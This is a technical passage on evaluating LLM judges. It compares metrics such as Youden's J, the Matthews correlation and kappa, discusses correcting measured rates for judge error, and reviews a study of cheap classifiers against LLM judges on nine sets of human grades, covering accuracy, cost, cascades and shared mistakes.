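Collot and colleagues argue that a judge with a higher J produces more reliable signals for comparing models. But J measures only the size of the signal, and a real comparison also has sampling noise. With *n* independent replies per model, the standard error of a small measured difference is about √(2*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*), so the number of replies needed to detect a given true difference is proportional to *y*(1 − *y*)/J².

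This quantity is 0.418 for judge A and 0.425 for judge B at the gold set's rate of violations, so the two judges would need almost the same number of replies. Judge A has a much higher J, but its extra false alarms add noise.

Collot and colleagues' other example contradicts their conclusion. Two judges checked 1,000 replies for a formatting behavior present in 20% of them. The first judge had 50 true positives and 20 false positives, and the second had 40 true positives and no false positives. J is 0.225 for the first and 0.200 for the second, so balanced accuracy ranks the first higher. But the quantity above is 1.29 for the first and 0.96 for the second, so the second would need about a quarter fewer replies to detect the same difference.

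The Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between verdicts and gold labels, takes this noise into account. It equals J × √(*x*(1 − *x*)/(*y*(1 − *y*))), and at any given true rate, a judge with a higher coefficient needs fewer replies. Judges A and B score 0.427 and 0.423, and the formatting judges score 0.353 and 0.408. Unlike J, the coefficient changes with the rate of violations, so it should be calculated at the rate expected in the models under test.

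With enough replies, noise stops mattering, and any judge with a positive J would rank the models correctly, as long as its error rates were the same for every model.

### The simulation

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each had three judges and five models. The judges' TPR and FPR were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the models' true rates ranged from 1% to 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Each metric then chose a judge from a simulated gold set:

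| Metric | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Class-averaged F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

In the main text, the loss from using accuracy or F1 is roughly 30–50% greater than the loss from using balanced accuracy. But in the table, it is about twice as great for accuracy and nearly three times as great for F1.

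The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The main text lists 800 gold labels and 200 replies per model, while the appendix lists 2,000 of each for the same table. The discrepancy could affect the margins between metrics but probably not their order, because balanced accuracy came first at every size tested, from 25 to 51,000.

A bigger problem is that the simulation draws TPR and FPR independently and uniformly, so half of the judges have a negative J and tend to rank models backwards. A metric can gain a large advantage just by avoiding those judges. Researchers usually choose among several real judges that are all clearly better than chance. The published checks vary the size and balance of the gold set but don't limit the judges to a realistic range, so the 4.5-point lead over class-averaged F1 may not hold for real judges.

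### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the formula for *x* gives an estimate of the true rate:

*x* = (*y* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes TPR is greater than FPR, meaning the judge is better than guessing.

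Suppose judge A reports violations in 30% of a new model's replies. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.145) / 0.614 = 25%. Judge B should report about 20% for the same model, which also corrects to 25%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected rate is right on average only when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), where FNR is the share of violations the judge misses. The uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when it is above. The value is 38% for judge A and 15% for judge B, which is why judge B came closer on a gold set with 8.3% violations.

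The correction adds uncertainty, because TPR and FPR are themselves estimates and because dividing by J magnifies every error. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *x*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *n* is the number of new replies, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of negative and positive gold labels. If judge A graded 1,000 replies from the new model, the 95% interval would be roughly 19% to 32%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval of 27% to 33%, which doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

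Experts could instead spend the same time grading a sample of the new model's replies themselves. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this direct grading, assuming the judge can grade unlimited replies for free. If its recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for it to do so. A judge with 83% on both, similar to o3-mini on JudgeEval, would fall just short. None of seven judges met the general condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

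The correction is more useful if one set of gold labels can serve many models. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the new model's true rate differs from the gold set's, as long as TPR and FPR stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption, which it lists as a limitation, when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs.

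### PaperBench scores that should be impossible

PaperBench provides a simple test of that assumption. SimpleJudge with o3-mini scored 0.83 on every metric in JudgeEval's main results. If it correctly passed 83% of met criteria and correctly failed 83% of unmet ones, an attempt that met nothing would still get an expected score of 17%. Starace and colleagues report much lower scores for most agents, and correcting those scores gives absurd results:

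| Agent's model | Reported score | "Corrected" score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | −22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | −21% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | −20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | −17% |
| o1 | 13.2% | −6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 6% |

The exact split between recall and specificity is uncertain, but even a false positive rate of 10% would be too high to fit the first four agents' results, so SimpleJudge must have wrongly passed far fewer criteria on the agents' attempts than on JudgeEval.

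Automatic zeros are part of the explanation, mainly those that attempts without a `reproduce.sh` script get on all Execution and Result Match criteria.

The zeros can't explain the low scores on Code Development, which doesn't require the script. GPT-4o's attempts scored 7.7% there, well below 17%. Starace and colleagues observed that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, so many of these failures were probably easy for a judge to spot because the code was missing.

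Suppose the judge never passes an obvious failure but passes 17% of the harder ones. The o3-mini agent's score of 2.6% would then mean that harder failures made up at most 15% of its criteria by weight, even if every pass it received was a mistake.

A judge's false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of failures it grades, and better agents may produce failures that are harder to catch, such as complete code with a subtle mistake. Suppose a weak agent meets 5% of its criteria and the judge wrongly passes 2% of the rest, while a stronger agent meets 25% and the judge wrongly passes 10% of the rest. If the judge's recall is 83% for both, the measured scores are about 6% and 28%. The measured gap is then 22 points, compared with a true gap of 20 and the 13 we would expect from JudgeEval's J of 0.66.

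### When a correction makes the comparison worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J on the biology questions was 0.181 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.528 for Qwen's. The gap was similar with Mistral Large as the judge, at 0.094 against 0.382. On the math questions, J didn't clearly differ between the two models with either judge.

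Fiedler then compared several estimates of how much more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen. These are the results with Gemma 4 31B as the judge:

| Estimate | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Uncorrected | −0.115 | −0.038 |
| Same correction for both models | −0.218 | −0.057 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.066 | −0.008 |
| PPI++ | +0.137 | −0.008 |

In biology, the uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction nearly doubled that model's apparent lead. It uses the same FPR for both models, so the FPR cancels and the correction divides the measured difference by J. Because J is below 1, this enlarges the difference even when it favors the wrong model. The published figures match division by Qwen's J (−0.115 / 0.528 = −0.218).

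Correcting each model with its own error rates removes this problem but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The biology interval ran from −0.641 to 0.346. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also corrected the two sides of a comparison separately and got an interval from −0.146 to 0.197, so the data couldn't show which side was higher.

PPI++ starts from human labels for some of a model's answers and uses the judge's verdicts on the rest to adjust the estimate. It gives the judge less weight when the judge is poor. In biology it got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and in math its interval included the true value. But it needs new human labels for every model.

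In the math results, J looked similar for the two models, yet both the uncorrected verdicts and the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when there was practically none. Fiedler therefore treats similar values of J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. ProfBench's bias index uses pass rates to check for the same kind of unfairness, but doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

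### Choosing a metric by purpose

J and balanced accuracy are a good starting point for comparing models. They don't change just because one gold set has more positives than another, and a high J limits how much a correction can magnify a mistake. But they give both classes equal weight, which isn't always what the user wants.

If we know how much worse one error is than the other, we can choose between the judges directly. Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so at this rate of violations it is the better choice if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) deals with a case where misses are worse. When a model screens papers for a literature review, people usually catch the irrelevant papers later, but the relevant papers it rejects are lost.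 Models with similar F1 scores can lose very different numbers of relevant papers, so the study reports those losses separately.

Precision matters most when a false pass has serious consequences and someone will act on each "met" verdict. For instance, a company might release a product because a judge passed it. In training, a false pass rewards a model for bad work. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests judges that could provide training rewards and reports false positive and false negative rates as well as F1 and kappa. Precision depends on the pass rate, so it must be measured on material with a realistic pass rate.

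*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found that F1 for one class is a poor metric on its own. On a paired test, 13 of 15 models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, yet many of them had an F1 above 0.6. A model could reach an F1 of about 0.68 by always giving the same answer.

Kappa makes more sense when the gold labels are themselves uncertain, as when they come from a single physician. Collot and colleagues' objection, that correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when the truth is known, doesn't apply to such labels. Kappa also lets researchers measure a judge's agreement with an expert on the same scale as agreement between two experts.

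Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one class is rare. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out and reports other measures, including Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* also uses AC1. AC1 may suit two human graders on unbalanced data, but it is risky for choosing a judge. On Meta's 1,000 replies, AC1 is 0.80 for judge A, 0.87 for judge B and 0.91 for the useless judge that never reports a violation, whose kappa is 0.

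Class-averaged F1 is still worth reporting because HealthBench, ProfBench and other judge benchmarks use it. Researchers can report it for comparison with earlier results and choose their judge by another metric.

### A high F1 that hides missed failures

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models help with teaching English as a second language, for example by planning lessons. It compared LLM judges with the majority verdict of education practitioners. DeepSeek V3.2 had the best result, with an F1 of 0.942 and a kappa of 0.746.

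Both describe the same verdicts, and the other published figures explain the difference. Accuracy was 0.911, precision 0.943 and recall 0.941. Those three numbers determine the four counts, which for every 1,000 criteria are approximately:

| | Practitioners: met | Practitioners: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 724 | 44 |
| Judge: not met | 45 | 187 |

About 77% of the criteria were met, as in HealthBench, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would again have an F1 of 0.87. DeepSeek's class-averaged F1 is about 0.875. Its specificity is about 0.81, so it marked as met nearly one in five of the criteria that the responses failed.

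This matters because Edgell and colleagues say their priority is catching failures, since a poor response could reach learners. Their target for recall is at least 0.80, but the recall they report appears to be for met criteria rather than failures. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge, partly because its verdicts never changed across three repeated gradings. The same calculation gives it a specificity of about 0.78, slightly below the target if that applies to failures.

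The paper's main text also gives the chosen judge a kappa of 0.746, but the appendix lists 0.719 for that judge and 0.746 for DeepSeek. The main text uses a subset of 326 criteria, so the match with DeepSeek's figure could be a coincidence. Readers can't check this without the counts.

### What a paper should report

The first thing to report is the four counts (true and false positives and negatives), separately for each task and each model graded. Readers can calculate any metric in this section from these counts. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in code, publishes them for six groups of 100 judgments. Specificity is 0.91 when the groups are pooled, but ranges from 0.81 to 0.97 across the individual groups.

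Counts alone don't answer every question, so a paper should also include:

- The verdicts themselves, if possible, or at least how often two judges made errors on the same items. Without this, nobody can make a paired comparison.
- The class treated as positive, the formula for any averaged metric, and the score of a judge that always gives the more common answer.
- Recall, specificity and J, with intervals that resample whole tasks. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models being compared too, with its own interval.
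- The number of automatic zeros, counted separately from the judge's verdicts. Otherwise they make the judge look better at recognizing failures than it is.
- The agreement between human graders on the same metric, and whether the judge was compared with individual grades or with a majority.
- Whether the models' scores are corrected, and whose answers supplied the error rates. If J is low or varies between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the estimator with the most favorable result.

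## Cheap classifiers against LLM judges on nine sets of human grades

Most of the judges above write out their verdicts, often after long reasoning. But a judge only has to choose between a few permitted answers, and a classifier can do that without writing anything. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two such classifiers with three low-priced LLM judges on 5,003 human-graded pairs, each consisting of an attempt and a criterion. They published the study in September 2026 and added the second classifier in a later revision.

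### How the classifiers work

Jev, made by the company TypeSafe, takes an attempt, one question per criterion and the permitted answers to each question. It returns only a probability for each permitted answer. For example, it might return 0.83 for "met" and 0.17 for "not met", and the more probable answer becomes the verdict.

The probabilities also indicate the classifier's confidence. With two possible answers, the researchers measure confidence as twice the probability's distance from 0.5, so 0.83 gives 2 × (0.83 − 0.5) = 0.66. The drawback is that a classifier produces no explanation that people could read to see where it went wrong.

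Perplexity's Decider takes requests in the same form. It is the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B, trained further on about 626,000 examples. TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data.

Accuracy still depends on how the prompt is worded. Jev graded 69.4% of a set of chemistry criteria correctly when it received only the text of each criterion. A fixed instruction that defined "met" and "not met" raised this to 80.1%, but the same instruction lowered the Decider's accuracy on HealthBench by 7.6 points.

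### The nine panels

The graded pairs come from seven public benchmarks, which the researchers divided into nine panels. Two panels have only met/not-met criteria:

- RiceChem has 819 pairs from 121 students' answers to college chemistry questions. The gold label is a teaching assistant's grade.
- HealthBench has 406 pairs from 200 chatbot replies, and the gold label is the physicians' majority. The sample leaves out ties and takes about equal numbers of replies that met all, some or none of their criteria. This lowers the pass rate to 54%, from 77% in the full data, and removes many of the most contested cases.

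The other seven panels cover essays by English learners, chatbot conversations, assistant replies and long answers to questions. Most of their criteria have three to five levels. Each panel is a 10% or 20% sample of a benchmark, drawn before any judge ran. The gold label is usually the raters' average, rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. Rounding halves up matters for the essays, because two raters graded each one and 47% of the averages fall halfway between levels.

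The LLM judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the main runs, they graded one criterion per call, using the same criterion texts as the classifiers.

### Chemistry answers and medical replies

These are the results for the two met/not-met panels, in percent. The balanced accuracies follow from the published error counts.

| Judge | RiceChem accuracy | RiceChem balanced | HealthBench accuracy | HealthBench balanced |
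|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| Decider | 80.3 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| Luna | 77.8 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemini | 76.1 | 76.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek | 79.2 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| Always "met" | 59.5 | 50.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

On RiceChem, both classifiers scored higher than all three LLM judges and cost far less. On HealthBench, Gemini came first and Jev second.

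Jev graded the chemistry answers leniently. It wrongly passed 32% of the unmet criteria, compared with 21% for Gemini, and wrongly failed 10% of the met ones, compared with 26% for Gemini. A teacher who mainly wanted to catch mistakes might therefore prefer Gemini, despite its lower accuracy.

None of the five did as well on RiceChem as a much older approach, which is to train a small language model on graded answers. *Autorubric* cites an accuracy of 86.8% for RoBERTa, which earlier researchers had trained on answers to the same four exam questions. RoBERTa may not have been tested on exactly the same answers as the five, and this method needs about a thousand graded answers for training, whereas Jev and the LLM judges had no examples from the exam.

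### Ratings on a scale

On the other panels, a verdict counts as correct only if it matches the label's level exactly. The last column shows how often one rater matched the rounded average of the others:

| Panel | Jev | Decider | LLM judges | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learner essays) | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1–29.8 | 51.4 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2–54.6 | – |
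| LFQA (long answers) | 68.7 | 69.5 | 65.0–71.6 | 55.4 |
| FED (single chatbot turns) | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7–60.6 | 63.8 |
| FED (whole conversations) | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7–56.9 | 64.9 |
| USR (Topical-Chat replies) | 62.0 | 60.6 | 58.8–65.6 | 61.7 |
| USR (PersonaChat replies) | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.8–60.6 | 72.6 |

Jev and the LLM judges did very badly on the essays because they were too strict, rating them on average 0.8 to 1.3 levels below the labels. Adding one level to every Jev rating would raise its accuracy from 13.4% to 50.4%, about the same as a human rater's.

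A likely reason is that the raters had been trained to grade English learners in grades 8 to 12, while the judges saw only the written scale. The scale's third level for grammar is "some errors", and the criterion described the top level as "native-like facility". A judge comparing the essays with native writing would give low grades. But the Decider read the same text and gave grades close to the raters', and the researchers can't explain why. The Decider may have scored high on HelpSteer2 because its training data included labels from that benchmark.

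### "Not significantly worse" doesn't mean "as good"

Each classifier has 27 comparisons with the LLM judges, three on each of the nine panels. Rao and Callison-Burch resampled whole attempts to get an interval for each difference in accuracy, then sorted the comparisons into three groups:

- *Separated*: the 95% interval excludes zero, so one judge is significantly more accurate.
- *Parity*: the 90% interval lies entirely within five points of zero, so any difference is probably small.
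- *Inconclusive*: neither is true.

| Result for the classifier | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Separated, more accurate | 4 | 8 |
| Separated, less accurate | 4 | 5 |
| Parity | 8 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 9 |

When the LLM judges read whole rubrics instead of single criteria, Jev was significantly worse than the judges in 3 of 27 comparisons and the Decider in 6. When the judges read single criteria, each classifier was also significantly worse in at most 6 of 27.

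Many of the remaining comparisons had too little data to settle the question, so this result is weaker than it sounds. On the set of whole conversations, Luna scored only 0.4 points below Jev, but with just 25 conversations, the interval runs from 7.0 points below Jev to 6.8 above. The gap on the essays was slightly larger, at 0.6 points, but it counts as parity because 258 essays give a much narrower interval. On HealthBench, Gemini's lead of 2.5 points over Jev is inconclusive, because replacing Gemini with Jev might do anything from losing six points of accuracy to gaining one.

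The researchers chose the five-point margin after seeing the results. With a three-point margin, only one of Jev's eight parity results would remain, the one with Luna on the essays. Even that result does little to recommend Jev, since both judges got about 86% of the essay ratings wrong.

With 27 tests, one or two separations would be expected by chance. After a correction for this, only four of Jev's eight separations remain, two in each direction.

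### What the classifiers save

The difference in price is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. These are the totals for all nine panels:

| Judge | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| Decider | $0.06 | about 2.5 minutes |
| Luna | $1.84 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek | $4.18 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini | $20.59 | 16 minutes |

Across both setups, the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers and took 5 to 350 times as long.

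Gemini cost 325 times as much as Jev. Gemini's input was about 11 million tokens and Jev's about 1.5 million, because Gemini received the attempt and the instructions again for each criterion. Each input token also cost 18 times as much, so Gemini's input alone cost 130 times Jev's total. Gemini's output, most of it reasoning, cost another 195 times Jev's total, while Jev's output is free.

At this scale the saving is only a few dollars, but it would matter more when training a model with a judge's verdicts as rewards. A million verdicts on similar material would cost about $13 with Jev, $370 with Luna and $4,110 with Gemini.

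The material was short, though (the longest attempt on the seven rated panels had 1,114 words), so the study doesn't show whether a classifier could grade something as long as a code repository.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

A classifier could also work with an LLM judge. In a *cascade*, a cheap judge grades every case, and a more expensive judge regrades those where the cheap judge's confidence is low. This costs less than using the expensive judge on every case. It might also be more accurate, if each judge handles the cases it is better at.

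Whether it is more accurate depends on where the two judges make their mistakes. Suppose a cheap judge grades 1,000 criteria, keeps 600 verdicts and passes on 400. It is right on 540 of the 600 it keeps. The expensive judge is right 82% of the time overall. Its errors might be independent of the cheap judge's, or it might make the same 60 mistakes on the kept criteria:

| Correct verdicts | Independent errors | Shared errors |
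|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, on the 600 it keeps | 540 | 540 |
| Expensive judge, on the same 600 | 492 | 540 |
| Expensive judge, on the 400 passed on | 328 | 280 |
| Expensive judge alone, on all 1,000 | 820 | 820 |
| Cascade | 868 | 820 |

The cascade is 4.8 points more accurate than the expensive judge alone when errors are independent, but no more accurate when errors are shared. In both cases, it avoids 60% of the expensive judge's cost.

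The verdicts on the 400 criteria passed on are the same with or without the cascade, because the expensive judge gives them either way. The gain therefore depends only on the criteria the cheap judge keeps:

gain = share kept × (cheap judge's accuracy − expensive judge's accuracy, both on the kept criteria)

In the independent case, this is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.82) = 0.048. The cascade can beat the expensive judge only if the cheap judge does better than the expensive one on the easy cases, no matter how good the expensive judge is on the hard ones.

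Rao and Callison-Burch used the verdicts they had already collected to calculate what cascades would have scored. On HealthBench, the cascade used Jev's verdict in 270 cases and Gemini's in the other 136. Among the 270, Jev alone was right in 18 and Gemini alone in 10. The cascade therefore got eight more verdicts right out of 406 than Gemini would have by itself, a gain of 2.0 points that could easily be chance. This was the largest gain over the best single judge in the main runs.

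No cascade of Jev and a low-priced LLM judge gained more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers reran the LLM judges with other settings. The 2.7-point figure is optimistic because they picked the confidence threshold that worked best on the same data they used for scoring.

The savings carried over more reliably to held-out data. The researchers also chose thresholds on half of each panel to match the best LLM judge, then tested them on the other half. On seven of the nine panels, these cascades cost less than half as much as that judge. They were 0.2 to 1.8 points less accurate than the judge on six of the seven and 1.2 points more accurate on RiceChem, where Jev alone was already more accurate than the judge.

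On the essays, the cascade saved almost nothing. Jev's confidence was about as high when its ratings were wrong as when they were right, so nearly every case had to go to Gemini.

### The same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of the seven rated panels to see how often the three LLM judges made the same errors. The judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

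Some repeats would happen even if the judges' errors were independent, especially if all the judges are strict. The researchers calculated how many to expect in that case. For example, if Jev gave an essay's grammar a 1 and the label was 2, they checked how often each LLM judge gave a 1 to other essays whose grammar label was 2. This calculation predicted repeats in 50.3% of the verdicts, about half the real figure.

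The LLM judges repeated the Decider's most confident mistakes less often, in 86.5% of verdicts, but this was still well above the 47.9% expected if their errors were independent. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine panels in at least one of the ways the researchers ran it.

The judges may make some of the same mistakes because they share training data. The Decider's makers labeled some of its training examples with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as Luna.

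Some of the shared mistakes may also be labeling errors. In one answer in the LFQA panel, ChatGPT wrote that LED TVs create images with light-emitting diodes. Two of three raters called the answer entirely accurate. Jev and the LLM judges all rated it partially accurate, and the LLM judges pointed out that these TVs are LCD screens with LED backlights.

In the USR panel, one criterion asked whether a reply made good use of a given fact. Eighteen replies had no given fact, but the raters marked all 18 as meeting the criterion. Jev marked 16 of them as not meeting it, and each LLM judge did the same for 12 or 13.

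Of Jev's 84 most confident mistakes, 72 were on items that several raters had graded, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. But on HealthBench, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 most confident mistakes, and the LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts. So disagreement among raters can't explain all the repeats.

Combining the three LLM judges didn't help much either. Their middle verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's. If the judges make the same mistakes, combining their verdicts usually won't correct them.

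### Whole rubrics, more reasoning and pricier models

The researchers reran the LLM judges in three ways. They let each judge read the whole rubric in one call, set its reasoning effort to high, or replaced it with a more expensive model from the same company. The replacements were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows the change in accuracy in points, first for all nine panels and then without the essays, which make up 31% of the pairs:

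| Change | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric: accuracy | +1.5 / −0.5 | +1.4 / −0.7 | +0.3 / +1.2 |
| Whole rubric: cost | −45% | −44% | −36% |
| High effort: accuracy | 0.0 / −0.1 | +0.5 / −0.4 | −0.4 / +0.4 |
| High effort: cost | +25% | +108% | +12% |
| Pricier model: accuracy | +2.1 / +0.5 | −1.8 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +1.5 |
| Pricier model: cost | 8 times | 3 times | 3.5 times |

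(The costs hold prices constant, because the service that ran DeepSeek's models charged different rates on different days.)

*Autorubric* recommends a separate call for each criterion to prevent halo effects. In this study, separate calls had no clear advantage in accuracy. The two methods were at parity in all six comparisons on RiceChem and HealthBench.

The method did change individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of the pairs when it read the whole rubric, but it also changed 14% of its verdicts when given the same whole-rubric request twice. The rubrics were short, averaging between two and ten criteria per attempt on each panel, so a judge might do worse with the hundreds of criteria in a PaperBench rubric.

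Having the judge read a whole rubric at once cut the number of calls by 80% but the cost by much less, because most of the cost came from output, and the judge still has to reason about each criterion and explain its verdict.

It also reduced the savings from cascades. If Jev's grade on one criterion is uncertain, the LLM judge has to read the whole attempt again, so sending the judge one criterion can cost nearly as much as sending all of them. In one cascade on the Topical-Chat replies, 38% of the criteria went to the judge, but these were spread over 82% of the replies. Cascades cost less than half as much as the best LLM judge on only four panels, down from seven.

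Paying for more reasoning or a bigger model had little effect outside the essays. Google's more expensive model was slightly worse, probably because it was older. The more expensive models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident mistakes. The researchers didn't test the companies' best models, which might repeat fewer of these mistakes.

### Judges that never read the answer

Some baselines that ignore the attempt did surprisingly well. On HelpSteer2, always guessing each criterion's most common level was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.6% for Jev and 54.6% for Gemini, the best LLM judge. The Decider scored 63.1%, which wasn't significantly better than this baseline.

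The guess has an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose the most common levels from the same labels they used to score it. It also doesn't distinguish better replies from worse ones, so its weighted kappa, which counts large misses more heavily, is zero, compared with 0.29 to 0.34 for Jev and the LLM judges and 0.47 for the Decider. The judges could therefore tell good replies from bad ones to some extent, but they often chose different levels from the raters.

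On LFQA, a guess based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer was right 68.1% of the time, and no judge was significantly more accurate. Accuracy on these two panels is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a judge reads.

A judge's verdict can also be predictable from the wording of the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, grade answers with rubrics from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. They then trained classifiers to predict its verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. The classifiers did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8, even after the researchers corrected for unequal numbers of "met" and "not met" verdicts.

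That alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers may fail a criterion that requires an exact drug dose, so a classifier could learn to predict "not met" from the word "dose".

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers to the same question, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to fail it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. When the researchers instead kept the answer and reversed the criterion's meaning, the judge changed its verdict in only 17% or 32% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer.

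Mistral-7B may have written some of the answers or reversed criteria badly, which would make the judge look worse than it was. Other judges have done much better on this kind of test, including the one that graded deliberately flawed spreadsheets in *MBABench-2.0*.
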